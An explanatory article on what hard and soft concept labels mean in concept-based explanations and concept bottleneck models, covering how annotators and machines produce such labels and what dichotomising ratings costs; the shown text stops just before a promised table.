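# Hard and Soft Concept Labels in Concept-Based Explanation

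## Concepts, labels and what a value such as 0.7 can mean

Concept-based explanation methods describe how a machine learning model reached its output in terms of features people have names for. An image classifier turns pixels into an answer through many intermediate numbers that have no stated meaning. A concept-based explanation relates the answer to named features, called concepts, such as "red wing" in a photograph of a bird or "bone spur" in a knee x-ray. To find concepts inside a model, or to build them into one, researchers usually need examples with concept labels, which record whether each concept is present or how much of it there is. In most datasets, a concept is labelled 1 if present and 0 if absent. Others allow values in between, and what those values measure varies by dataset.

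*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that classifies photographs by type of place. The explanation for one photograph classified as a bedroom is a weighted list of 37 concepts, beginning with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table, +1.3 for sky and −1.3 for a sofa. Only concepts present in the picture count towards the total, so a bed and a sofa together contribute 4.2 − 1.3 = 2.9 in favour of "bedroom". If the sofa's label were 0.7 instead of 1, its contribution would shrink to −0.91. The total could still be calculated, but interpreting it would require knowing whether 0.7 meant that the sofa was mostly visible behind the bed, that an annotator was fairly sure it was a sofa, or that it was something between a sofa and an armchair.

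### Explaining a finished model

The bedroom list is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that researchers fit it to a model that has already been trained. They run the model on a separate set of images with concept labels and look for a relation between those labels and the model's outputs or internal numbers. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced an influential method of this kind, called TCAV. To find out whether stripes matter when a model recognizes zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, records the numbers that both sets produce in one layer of the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "striped" inside the model. For each zebra picture, the analyst calculates whether a small step in that direction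 raises the model's output for "zebra". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which it does. Because even a meaningless set of pictures yields some direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5.

TCAV needs only a yes-or-no label for each example, since a picture belongs either to the striped set or to the random one. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (2019) describes a variant for microscope images of tissue that uses measurements instead. The concept can be the area of the cell nuclei, and a linear regression replaces the classifier. The resulting direction points towards larger nuclei, whereas TCAV's would point from images without the concept to images with it.

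### Concept bottleneck models

Post-hoc methods depend on the trained model having learned the concept on its own. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) instead trains the model to predict the concepts. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The concept predictor, g, takes the input x and outputs one number for each concept, called the concept score. The class predictor, f, takes those scores and outputs the final answer, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). The scores are called a bottleneck because the class predictor should receive information about the input only through them. To convert an ordinary network into a CBM, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept and add a training penalty that pulls each unit's output towards its concept's label.

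The design is attractive because a person can both read the scores behind a decision and change them. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) calls these properties interpretability and intervenability. If the score for "bone spur" is high because of an artefact in the x-ray, a radiologist can overwrite it, which is called an intervention, and the class predictor then recomputes the severity of the arthritis from the corrected value.

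Koh and colleagues tested the design on two datasets, one with ordinal concept labels and one with binary labels. The first has 36,369 knee x-ray observations from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and the task is to predict the severity of osteoarthritis on a four-level scale. Radiologists graded its ten concepts, such as the narrowing of the joint space, in ordered steps. The second, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and the task is to name the species. Koh and colleagues selected 112 concepts, such as whether the wing is red, from the 312 binary attributes per image that Caltech lists for the dataset. They set each concept's value by majority vote within a species, so every photograph of a species has the same labels. According to Saralajew and colleagues, CUB is still the standard visual benchmark for CBMs.

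There are three ways to train the two parts, and they differ in what the class predictor sees.

- In independent training, the concept predictor learns to go from images to concept labels, and the class predictor separately learns to go from concept labels to answers. The two meet only when the model is in use, at which point the class predictor receives scores although it learned from labels.
- In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first. The class predictor then learns from its scores, errors included.
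- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising the error on the task plus λ times the error on the concepts. A large λ brings the result close to sequential training. As λ approaches zero the concept labels lose their influence, and the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer.

On the bird test photographs, the independent model named the wrong species in 24.0 percent of cases, the sequential model in 24.3 percent, and the joint model in 19.9 percent. A comparable network trained without concept labels erred in 17.5 percent. On the x-rays, all four performed about equally well. Koh and colleagues attribute the joint model's advantage on birds to its freedom to modify the concepts to suit the task. A score modified in this way may no longer match its name, which would make it harder to interpret.

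Later CBMs often don't use labels made for the task. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into supervised models, which learn from annotated concepts, and unsupervised ones, which either discover patterns and name them afterwards or rely on a pretrained model that links images and text. That model is usually CLIP, which converts pictures and phrases into vectors in a shared space, where a picture and a fitting phrase should be close together. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) makes a related division between sources of labels for post-hoc CBMs, which keep a trained network fixed and train only a small projection from its internal numbers to concept scores, plus a final classifier. The labels for the projection come either from another annotated dataset or from a model such as CLIP. In *Label-Free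 Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), for instance, no person labels any concept. Training makes each concept unit's output rise and fall across the training images with CLIP's similarity between the image and the concept's name.

### Labels, ratings and scores

A hard concept label is either 0 or 1, while a soft label can be any value from 0 to 1. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) defines a soft label as the probability that the concept is present given the image. Many other soft labels in use are not probabilities of that kind. The term covers all of them here, so a soft label needs a statement of what it measures.

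A rating records how much of a property there is, either as a fraction or as a step on an ordered scale. *ConceptM³oE* (2026), a model for diagnosing tissue samples, uses concepts rated on such a scale. A language model reads the pathology report and grades mitotic activity, the rate at which cells are dividing, as absent, rare, present but not increased, increased, or high. For training, each grade is converted to a row of one 1 and four 0s. This discards the order of the grades, because "rare" now differs from "absent" exactly as much as "high" does. A rating can therefore become a set of hard labels before it reaches the model. If the report does not mention a concept, training skips that concept rather than treating it as absent.

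Labels are the targets a model is trained on, and scores are its outputs. The two are easy to confuse because both can be numbers between 0 and 1, and because a model trained only on hard labels still produces scores such as 0.7. Schmalwasser and colleagues connect them by defining an ideal concept predictor as one that outputs the expected value of the label given the image. If the labels are all 0 or 1, a score of 0.7 then means that seven in ten of the images the model treats as similar to this one carry the label 1. If the labels are ratings of how red the wing is, the same score means an average redness of 0.7. Any ambiguity in the labels therefore carries over to the scores. Real predictors fall short of this ideal in several ways. One is leakage, in which scores carry useful information that the concept names do not express. Alshami and colleagues found more leakage in soft scores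 than in hard ones.

*UFO* (2023), a method for trading the understandability of an explanation against its faithfulness to the model, ranks binary concept values as the easiest for people to reason with, followed by probabilities and then unrestricted continuous values. For example, it compares a bed that is present or absent with a bed whose probability of being present is 0.74. The ranking concerns ease of use, and a binary value that is easy to read can still leave out what the reader needs to know. The 0.74 in this example is at least identified as a probability, whereas many published values are not.

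### Five readings of one number

Suppose a dataset gives the value 0.7 for "red wing". It could be one annotator's confidence that the wing is red, or the share of annotators who answered yes. It could be how red the wing is, or how much of it is red. It could also be the frequency of red wings in the species, or a similarity score that a machine computed between the photograph and the words.

One imagined photograph is enough to distinguish these. It shows a bird side-on in evening light, with a reddish patch on a dark wing. Most males of its species have such a patch, and no females do. All the values in the table are invented.

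| Reading | How the value arises | Value for this photograph | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | One annotator puts the chance that the wing is red at 90 percent | 0.9 | A clearer photograph |
| Annotator share | Six of ten annotators answer yes | 0.6 | A stricter definition of "red" |
| Extent | Red covers a fifth of the visible wing | 0.2 | A larger patch |
| Frequency in the species | Four in ten birds of the species have red on the wing | 0.4 | Nothing in this photograph |
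| Machine similarity | The image-text similarity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.7 | Different wording, or different training images |

All five values could be accurate at the same time. But rounding them to hard labels at a threshold of 0.5 gives 1 for confidence, annotator share and similarity, and 0 for extent and frequency. Whether the bird is labeled as having a red wing therefore depends on which of these quantities was recorded.

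Confidence describes how sure a person is that a concept is present. Collins and colleagues describe an annotator who is certain that a beak is not rounded but cannot decide between two other shapes, and who might say 70 percent dagger and 30 percent pointed. These percentages measure the annotator's doubt and do not mean that the beak is a mixture of the two shapes. Confidence values are well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the concepts to which an annotator assigns 0.7 turn out to be present. This test does not apply when 0.7 records the extent of a red patch on a wing, which is checked by measuring the wing.

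An annotator share looks similar, but it measures the proportion of annotators who chose a label. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset for detecting sarcasm in text, three people judge each item as sarcastic (1) or not (0), and the soft label is the mean of their answers. It can therefore be 0, 0.333, 0.667 or 1, but never exactly 0.7. The three agreed on 83.9 percent of the items, but agreement does not imply certainty. If ten annotators each think a wing is slightly more likely to be red than not, they will all answer yes and the share will be 1.0, although every one of them is in doubt. If seven are certain that the wing is red and three are certain that it is rust-coloured, the share is 0.7, although none of them is in doubt.

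There is some dispute about how to interpret such a split. One approach is to treat the three dissenters as mistaken and the majority answer as the best available estimate of the truth. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues instead that persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity in the concept, and that models should learn the whole distribution of answers. This argument is persuasive for a word like "red", because expertise cannot settle where red ends and rust begins. It is weaker when the annotators are hurried and the photograph is small, and one cannot distinguish the two situations from the share alone.

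Degree and extent are properties of the bird. "Red wing" can be measured on two scales, the area that is red and the purity of the colour. A black wing with a scarlet patch scores low on area and high on purity, while a uniformly rust-coloured wing scores high on area and low on purity. The area of cell nuclei, a concept in *Regression Concept Vectors*, doesn't have this ambiguity because its name specifies what to measure.

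Frequency describes a species, and researchers have often confused it with the other readings, or at least renamed it. For each species and attribute, CUB provides the percentage of times people judged the attribute present. *VL-Taboo* (2022) presents these figures as the probability of finding the attribute in an image of the class. *Evaluation of Output Embeddings for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2014) calls continuous per-species values for the same dataset a "confidence level". The meaning of the numbers has changed in a similar way for Animals with Attributes 2, a dataset of 50 animal classes that records how strongly people associate an attribute with an animal. *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (2022) rescales these strengths and explicitly interprets them as probabilities, because it needs probabilities for its purpose. Association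 can still differ from frequency. For example, most people associate lions strongly with manes, yet lionesses and cubs have none.

Some rating questions already mix degree with frequency. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (2025), a study of how language models combine ideas, has annotators rate "how much" a thing has a property on a scale from 1 to 10, but describes the steps of the scale with words of frequency such as "rarely", "usually" and "always". An apple that is always slightly red and an apple variety that is fully red half the time might both receive a 5, and no later processing could separate them.

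Machine similarity is the reading least connected to the wing itself. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP's scores for three sets of images: pictures of one class showing a given concept, pictures of the same class without it, and pictures of a second class that lacks it. On CUB, where the concepts were body parts such as wings and tails, the average scores were 15.58, 15.61 and 12.73. In half of the comparisons within a class, the pictures without the concept scored higher than the pictures with it. The scores therefore varied with the species and hardly at all with whether the part was visible, so they are closer to a species-level association than to an observation of the photograph.

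Raw similarities can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, define the "strength" of a concept as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This can be negative, whereas a share of annotators cannot. Rescaling hides the difference. In *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a classifier built on CLIP similarities, the lowest similarity for a concept in the training images becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the training images range from 10 to 20, a photograph that scores 17 receives 0.7. If one training image that scores 24 is added, the same photograph receives 0.5, even though nobody's opinion of it has changed.

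### Three questions to ask of any concept

Which readings are even possible depends on the concept, and three questions settle most of it.

Some concepts come in degrees. Radiologists grade joint-space narrowing, for example, and a hard label loses the difference between slight and severe narrowing. A vehicle either has a number plate or does not, so a value of 0.7 for "has a number plate" must express doubt, disagreement, frequency or similarity, and a hard label loses nothing about the plate itself.

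A concept that is visible in principle may be hidden in a particular input. According to *CUB 200 2011*, the technical report on the bird dataset, all 312 attributes are visual, and most describe the colour, pattern or shape of one body part. But a photograph taken from the front may not show the tail. The annotator then has no visible extent to measure for the tail's attributes, and must base any confidence rating on general knowledge of birds.

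A concept label can describe either the image or the category. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists "outside color: is red" alongside "behaviour: can swim", "diet: eats seeds" and "safety: is dangerous". A photograph can show an animal's colour but rarely its diet, which somebody has to know about that kind of animal. "Red wing" can describe one bird or its species, and the two labels can disagree. In the invented species above, four birds in ten have red on the wing, so a majority vote labels the whole species 0, including the male whose red patch is clearly visible in the photograph.

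## How annotators produce yes-or-no labels, confidence marks and ratings

Every concept label starts as someone's answer to a question, and the answer format limits what the label can mean. For CUB, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers answered 28 questions about each bird photograph, such as what colour the belly is. Each question has a list of options, fifteen for belly colour, and each option is one of the dataset's 312 binary attributes. Wah, Branson and colleagues based these attributes on a bird identification website (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Chosen options are recorded as 1 and the rest as 0, so a worker who picks only red for the belly also produces fourteen zeros, most of them for colours the worker may never have considered.

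Each attribute question about a photograph went to one worker with no special knowledge of birds. For the positions of body parts, Wah and colleagues took the median of five workers' clicks. They warned that attributes and part locations are more subjective and prone to error than species names. For example, some workers called a species' belly red, while others called it rufous, a reddish brown. Two photographs of one species may therefore carry different labels because the birds differ or because the workers do. The published data do not record who labelled what, so nobody can check whether a particular worker always prefers "rufous".

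Workers also marked how sure they were about each question as a whole, choosing "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". A separate mark covers parts that are not visible. Collins and colleagues point out that the confidence marks have no numerical values, so a researcher who needs a probability has to choose one, and that a single mark doesn't show which options the worker was unsure about. Suppose a worker picks red for the belly and marks "probably", which a researcher codes as 0.7. Giving each of the other fourteen colours the complementary value of 0.3 implies a belly with 0.7 + 14 × 0.3 = 4.9 colours on average. Dividing the remaining 0.3 equally among them gives each about 0.02. If the worker was hesitating only between red and rufous, rufous should get 0.3 and the others nothing. All three codings are consistent with the same mark, and the choice between them affects a model's accuracy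 when people use such values to correct it.

CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays, has an "uncertain" label. According to Collins and colleagues, this label does not distinguish a person's doubt about the x-ray from uncertainty that arose when the labels were extracted from existing records.

### Asking for probabilities directly

Collins and colleagues had people relabel some of the CUB test photographs with probabilities, to avoid guessing what "probably" meant. They recruited 89 participants through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Each answered all 28 questions for two photographs, which gives 89 × 2 × 28 = 4,984 answers. Participants ticked the options they thought plausible and dragged a bar for each one to show how probable it was. The dataset is called CUB-S.

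The most common values on the bars were 0 and 100, with another peak at 50, where each bar started. Some of the 50s may therefore be bars that participants never moved, rather than judgments of an even chance. Participants rarely chose "buff", a yellowish brown, even where it was the right colour, perhaps because few people use the word.

Collins and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, but a few were very poorly calibrated. On average, participants understated small probabilities and overstated large ones. Collins and colleagues suggest that people save effort by ticking only a few of the options, which leaves the others at 0, and by rounding a high probability up to 100.

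The good average should be read with some caution, because correct zeros for rare colours such as purple lower the error. For example, a participant might correctly leave 90 options at 0 and give 90 percent to ten others, of which six are present. The gap is zero for the first 90 options and 0.3 for the other ten, so the overall error is only 0.03, even though the participant is badly overconfident about the ten options rated above 0.

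The reference answers are a more serious difficulty. Collins and colleagues took them from the original CUB labels, averaged over all photographs of the species, and say that they are not definitive. In the invented species described earlier, four birds in ten have red on the wing. A participant who answers 100 for every bird with a red patch and 0 for every bird without one is right each time. But compared with the species average of 40 percent, the zeros look too low and the hundreds too high, which is the pattern Collins and colleagues report. The reference may therefore explain some of the apparent miscalibration, but probably not all of it, since a manual check also found plain mistakes. About half the photographs had been misclassified by several trained models, so the participants may also have faced harder pictures than usual.

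A bar can be ambiguous even when a participant places it carefully. The bars for one question usually added up to about 100, but some participants regularly went above that. A total of 150 is incoherent for beak shape if only one shape can be correct, but it can be sensible for wing colour, because a wing can be both black and white. A participant who gives 50 to black and 50 to white might be unsure which colour the wing is, or might mean that half of it is black, even though the instructions asked for a probability.

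### Concepts that come in degrees

Annotators answer much more consistently for some concepts than for others. In CUB-S, the totals for eye colour cluster around 100, while those for upperparts colour and size vary much more. Size is hard to judge from a photograph that contains nothing of known size. It also comes in degrees, so annotators must choose a cutoff for "small".

Labelling a beak "long" requires a comparison as well as a cut-off. A four-centimetre beak is long for a sparrow but short for a heron. An annotator who has just labelled fifty sparrows may compare it with sparrows while another compares it with all birds, so the two can agree on the beak's length and still give opposite labels. The CUB question avoids this by comparing the beak with the bird's own head, which gives every annotator the same standard. "Long for a sparrow" would also be clear, but the annotator would first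 have to recognize a sparrow, and the label would then depend on the category it is supposed to help predict.

To answer a yes-or-no question about a matter of degree, an annotator has to adopt a threshold. Suppose a wing has a redness of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each of ten annotators says yes if the redness exceeds a personal threshold. If their thresholds are spread evenly over the scale, six say yes, and the annotator share of 0.6 equals the redness. If all ten have thresholds near 0.5, they all say yes and the share is 1.0. The share can recover degree from binary answers only if annotators differ about what "red" means, so clear instructions that bring their thresholds together remove this information. With one annotator per photograph, as in CUB, there is no share to calculate, and the label for a borderline wing depends on who labels it.

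Radiologists can also differ in how much evidence they need before marking a finding as present. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* describes a study in which two groups of three radiologists looked for six findings in 1,100 chest x-rays. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Between individual readers, alpha was 0.51 for an enlarged heart and 0.23 for edema, or fluid in the lungs. The study attributes most of the disagreement on both to "subjective thresholding". Alpha was also 0.51 for fractures, mainly because readers overlooked them.

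The best way to combine several answers depends on why annotators disagree. When panels of three readers counted a fracture as present if any one of them reported it, agreement between panels was 0.75, compared with 0.64 for a majority vote. For an enlarged heart, the any-reader rule gave slightly lower agreement than a majority vote, 0.63 against 0.66. Under the any-reader rule, one reader can catch a finding that the others overlooked, but when the finding is a matter of degree, the rule amounts to using the lowest threshold in the group.

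All-or-none concepts are often, but not always, easier to agree on. *Semantic CT features and differentiation model* reports agreement on features of lung lesions using Fleiss' kappa, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Readers reached 0.89 for cavitation, a hollow space inside the lesion, but only 0.51 for spiculation, spikes radiating from its edge, and 0.27 for lobulation, a bumpy outline. The lowest value was 0.22, for a feeding vessel. A vessel either leads into the lesion or does not, so readers probably weren't disagreeing about degree, and the vessel may be hard to see.

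### Several ratings of the same nodule

Annotators using a rating scale do not have to choose a single threshold, but people also differ in how they use scales. One radiologist may give a typical lung nodule a 3 where another gives it a 4. One may keep to the middle of the scale while another uses the ends. For example, if one radiologist rates three nodules 1, 3 and 5 and another rates them 2, 3 and 4, they rank the nodules in the same order but agree on only one rating.

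The LIDC-IDRI collection of lung scans shows such differences. According to the Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA), which distributes the collection, four experienced chest radiologists examined each of 1,018 CT scans, first alone and then with the other three radiologists' anonymous marks in view. They did not have to agree in their final opinions. Because they had seen each other's marks, these opinions are not fully independent, and the radiologists might have agreed less otherwise.

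Radiologists rated nodules of at least 3 millimetres on nine characteristics, most of them on a scale from 1 to 5. *Semantic characteristic grading of pulmonary nodules based on deep neural networks* gives the example of a nodule whose four sphericity ratings were 3, 4, 2 and 5. On this scale 1 means linear, 3 means ovoid and 5 means round, so the ratings ranged from somewhat elongated to round. All four radiologists agreed that the nodule was soft tissue and had no calcification.

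*Measuring Interobserver Disagreement in Rating Diagnostic Characteristics of Pulmonary Nodule* compares radiologists' ratings of 1,880 nodules. Its disagreement index is based on the average difference between ratings of the same nodule, with 0 meaning identical ratings. The table shows this index and the share of ratings that went to the most common answer. That share is calculated from the 3,091 ratings per characteristic tabulated in *Semantic characteristic grading of pulmonary nodules based on deep neural networks*.

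| Characteristic | Disagreement index | Ratings on the most popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal structure | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| Calcification | 0.039 | 92.8% |
| Texture | 0.135 | 81.1% |
| Spiculation | 0.162 | 54.3% |
| Lobulation | 0.194 | 45.3% |
| Malignancy | 0.214 | 29.1% |
| Sphericity | 0.217 | 31.9% |
| Margin | 0.223 | 43.0% |
| Subtlety | 0.234 | 49.1% |

Radiologists seem to agree almost perfectly about internal structure because nearly every nodule is soft tissue, which leaves little room for disagreement. Low disagreement on texture probably has a similar explanation. The figures for malignancy, sphericity, margin and subtlety are more informative about the radiologists, because their ratings of those features vary.

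Some disagreement may come from the rating forms. TCIA warns that about 100 of the first 399 released cases used inconsistent scales for spiculation and lobulation. It also corrected its documentation in 2010 to say that 1 means none and 5 means marked. *Measuring Interobserver Disagreement in Rating Diagnostic Characteristics of Pulmonary Nodule* still lists these two scales the other way round. Reversing a scale doesn't change the size of a disagreement, but it labels a smooth nodule as spiky. Researchers also can't adjust for each radiologist's habits, because the first reader in one file may be a different person from the first reader in the next.

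Researchers have turned the same ratings into both soft and hard labels. *Nodule2vec* (2020) rescales five of the characteristics to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, a rating of 4 becomes 0.75. This number is a degree of roundness for sphericity, a radiologist's suspicion of cancer for malignancy, and how easy the nodule is to spot for subtlety, so one row of data contains soft labels with three different meanings. *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network for Lung Nodule Malignancy* (2018) converts the scales to binary labels. Its calcification label is 1 when calcification is absent, so anyone who assumes the usual convention will read these labels backwards.

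### What cutting a scale costs

Cutting a five-point scale into two categories can make annotators appear to agree more. When *Measuring Interobserver Disagreement in Rating Diagnostic Characteristics of Pulmonary Nodule* merges ratings 1 to 3 and ratings 4 to 5, the disagreement index falls from 0.194 to 0.117 for lobulation and from 0.162 to 0.092 for spiculation. The paper concludes that merging improves agreement, but its results for margin, or how sharply defined the nodule's edge is, are mixed. Cutting between 3 and 4 raises the index from 0.223 to 0.277, while cutting between 2 and 3 lowers it to 0.169. By the counts above, the lower cut puts only 12 percent of ratings in the smaller category, compared with 27 percent for the higher cut. Agreement is a poor measure of how much information the merged labels keep, because annotators agree more easily when most cases fall into one category.

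Correlation with the outcome is a better guide. Suppose that a rating X follows a normal distribution, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A hard label D is 1 when X exceeds a cut-off c and 0 otherwise, and p is the proportion of cases above the cut-off. The correlation between D and X is then

φ(c) / √(p(1 − p)),

where φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c. At the median, φ(0) = 0.399 and √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so the correlation is 0.798. For a cut-off that leaves 10 percent of cases above it, the calculation is 0.1755 / 0.3 = 0.585. If a target such as disease severity is linearly related to X, with random scatter around the line, cutting multiplies X's correlation with the target by the same number. A rating that correlates at 0.60 with severity would yield a hard label that correlates at 0.48 after a median cut and at 0.35 after the 10 percent cut.

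Annotation error weakens a rating in a similar way. *REC-CBM* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model for grading students' written answers, uses the classical definition of reliability, which is the variance of the true values divided by the total variance, including error. Random error multiplies a rating's correlation with the target by the square root of the rating's reliability, so a rating with a reliability of 0.81 keeps 90 percent of its correlation and one with 0.49 keeps 70 percent.

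The two losses are equal when the square root of the noisy rating's reliability is 0.798, which is a reliability of about 0.64. The noisy rating does worse than an error-free median cut only if its reliability is below that. If the cut is less even, the rating can be less reliable and still do better. The last column below shows roughly how many examples one would need to detect a weak relationship as well as with the uncut, error-free rating.

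| Cases on the smaller side of the cut | Correlation multiplied by | Break-even reliability | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.798 | 0.64 | 1.6 times as many |
| 30% | 0.759 | 0.58 | 1.7 times as many |
| 20% | 0.700 | 0.49 | 2.0 times as many |
| 10% | 0.585 | 0.34 | 2.9 times as many |

This comparison is too favourable to the hard label, since real yes-or-no judgements contain errors too. In the chest x-ray study, agreement between individual readers never exceeded 0.51. Suppose an annotator forms one impression of a nodule and can report it either as a rating or as a yes or no. Error in the impression affects both answers equally, but reducing the impression to a yes or no lowers the correlation by a further fifth, so the rating is the better label however unreliable the impression is. If the two questions produce impressions of different reliability, the rating is better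 whenever its reliability is more than 0.64 times that of the binary judgement. If the binary judgement has a reliability of 0.8, for example, the rating's must exceed 0.51.

Ratings do have one source of error that yes-or-no labels avoid. An annotator who uses only the middle of the scale, or only its ends, distorts the ratings without changing which side of the midpoint a case falls on. Strictness harms both formats, because a radiologist who rates everything one point lower is also less likely to say yes. If each annotator's distances from the midpoint are stretched by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of v, the correlation is multiplied by 1/√(1 + v²). This multiplier falls to 0.798, low enough to cancel the rating's advantage on its own, only when v reaches about 0.76, which would require annotators to use the scale very differently from one another.

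The case for ratings is stronger with several annotators. If their errors are independent, averaging four ratings raises reliability from 0.40 to 0.73, and the average matches the error-free median cut once single-rater reliability reaches 0.31. Averaging four yes-or-no answers also helps, but it produces an annotator share rather than a hard label.

The assumptions behind these figures can fail in either direction. An actual scale has only a few steps. If annotators use five points equally often, the steps reduce the correlation to 0.94 of its value, and the break-even reliability rises to about 0.72. On the other hand, many ratings are far from normally distributed. Cutting the texture ratings between 3 and 4 leaves 316 of 3,091 on the smaller side, close to the 10 percent case. Yet the resulting label correlates at 0.91 with the original rating, because 81 percent of the ratings were already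 5 and the cut does nothing to them. For malignancy, whose ratings are more spread out, the same cut gives 0.86. The much larger loss in the table applies to an underlying property that varies smoothly. There might be such variation among the nodules rated 5 for texture, or they might all be equally solid.

The target also need not vary linearly with the rating. If treatment changes only when a nodule passes a certain size, a hard label with its cutoff at that size contains all the information needed for the decision. A rating would still contain the same information, but a linear class predictor could not make full use of it. This is a good argument for hard labels where a field has an established threshold, but not where each annotator chooses one privately.

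### Labels made by machines

Human annotation is expensive, and people take longer to give probabilities than simple answers. Many recent CBMs therefore use machine-made values. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) had the language model GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, using prompts such as "describe what the axolotl looks like". A smaller language model split the sentences into short phrases, and an algorithm selected distinctive and varied ones. An image's concept score is the dot product of CLIP's vectors for the image and the phrase, so nobody has to annotate the images or train a concept predictor.

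Across eleven datasets, this model classified an average of 63.4 percent of images correctly after seeing one training image per class, compared with 51.7 percent for an ordinary linear classifier. With all the training images, the linear classifier did better, at 87.4 percent compared with 85.7 percent. These results show that the scores help to separate classes, but they are weak evidence that the scores are accurate labels, since Kazmierczak and colleagues found that CLIP scores can vary with the species even when the named part is out of view.

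Language models can also fill in a rating form much as a person would. For REC-CBM, three experts wrote the concepts and described each level of the scales, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then rated the students' answers. The models rated essays on five levels but short answers on only three, because Zhao and colleagues judged that a sentence or two gives too little evidence for finer distinctions. The prompt requires a short piece of evidence for every rating, forbids values between levels, and instructs the model to choose the "lower-supported level" when the evidence is ambiguous between two neighbours. If the model interprets this as the lower of the two, ambiguous evidence leads to a slightly lower rating, and the label doesn't record the ambiguity.

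The experts then reviewed the ratings and settled inconsistent cases by discussion and majority vote. The three datasets had about 374,000 concept ratings, which is a lot for three people to examine closely. Reviewing a proposed rating also differs from giving a new one, because a plausible suggestion is easy to accept.

REC-CBM handles the remaining errors inside the model. It treats each predicted concept score as a true value plus noise, estimates the noise in each concept, and reduces the influence of the noisier ones. In the simplest case, where the concepts are unrelated, it multiplies each score by its reliability. But the model learns the noise levels while fitting the final grades and the existing concept labels. It has no repeated ratings of the same answer to measure disagreement, so a consistent mistake by the language models would look like a reliable rating.

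A different approach is to filter machine-made labels. In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) ask a language model to list the important features of each class. An object detector, Grounding-DINO, then searches each training image for its class's features and returns boxes with confidence values. A box counts only if its confidence is at least 1 − λ. Li and Huai choose λ with conformal risk control, which uses separate calibration images to keep the average of some loss on new images below a chosen limit. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution, only that the calibration and new images are exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information.

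This guarantee depends on the three losses Li and Huai use, which measure whether the selected concepts fit the image better than other classes' concepts do, cover the full list for the class, and differ from one another. Li and Huai calculate all three from similarities between vectors, without comparing any label with a person's judgement of the image. Each loss also stays the same or falls as the set of concepts grows, so adding "long tail" to the labels of a bird whose tail is out of the picture can help to meet the guarantee. The procedure then discards the confidence values, giving a 1 to every concept that passes the threshold and a 0 to every other concept. With a threshold of 0.5, boxes with confidences of 0.55 and 0.95 produce identical labels.

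## Labelling features that cannot be seen in the image

An annotator may have to say whether a bird in a photograph has a forked tail. If the tail is in view and has no fork, the feature is absent. If the tail is out of frame, the annotator may still know that the feature is present but hidden, because they recognise the species or have seen the same bird in another photograph. Otherwise they cannot tell.

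The fork in a bird's tail can be visible in a photograph, hidden or absent. A hard label has only two values, so at least two of these states must share one. If the label records what the photograph shows, hidden and absent forks both get a 0. If it records what the bird has, hidden and visible forks both get a 1, and an annotator who cannot tell whether a hidden tail is forked has to guess.

Giving a hidden feature a soft label of 0.5 makes it indistinguishable from a borderline one. A fully visible tail would also get 0.5 if its notch were so shallow that half of all annotators would call it forked. A better photograph would resolve the label for the hidden tail but not for the notched one. The shallow notch is also evidence for species with notched tails, whereas a hidden tail is not evidence for any species.

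A score of 0.5 is not neutral either. Suppose one bird in ten in a dataset has a forked tail, and a linear class predictor adds four times the "forked tail" score to its total for a fork-tailed species. An average bird contributes 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 to that total. A bird whose hidden tail is scored 0.5 contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2.0, so cropping the tail out of the image makes the fork-tailed species look more likely. The neutral score in this dataset would be 0.1.

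### What each coding teaches

Models usually learn yes-or-no concepts by minimising binary cross-entropy. For a score p and a label t, this loss is

−t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p).

It is smallest when p equals t or, for images that the model cannot tell apart, when p is the average of their labels.

An invented species has 60 photographs. The tail is out of frame in 20 of them, forked in 36 and visibly unforked in 4. The model currently gives one of the 20 photographs without a visible tail a score of 0.8 for "forked tail". For each of six codings, the table shows the loss for that photograph and the score that training would eventually produce in two extreme cases. In the first, the model detects that the tail is out of frame and treats the 20 photographs as a separate group. In the second, it identifies only the species and gives all 60 photographs the same score.

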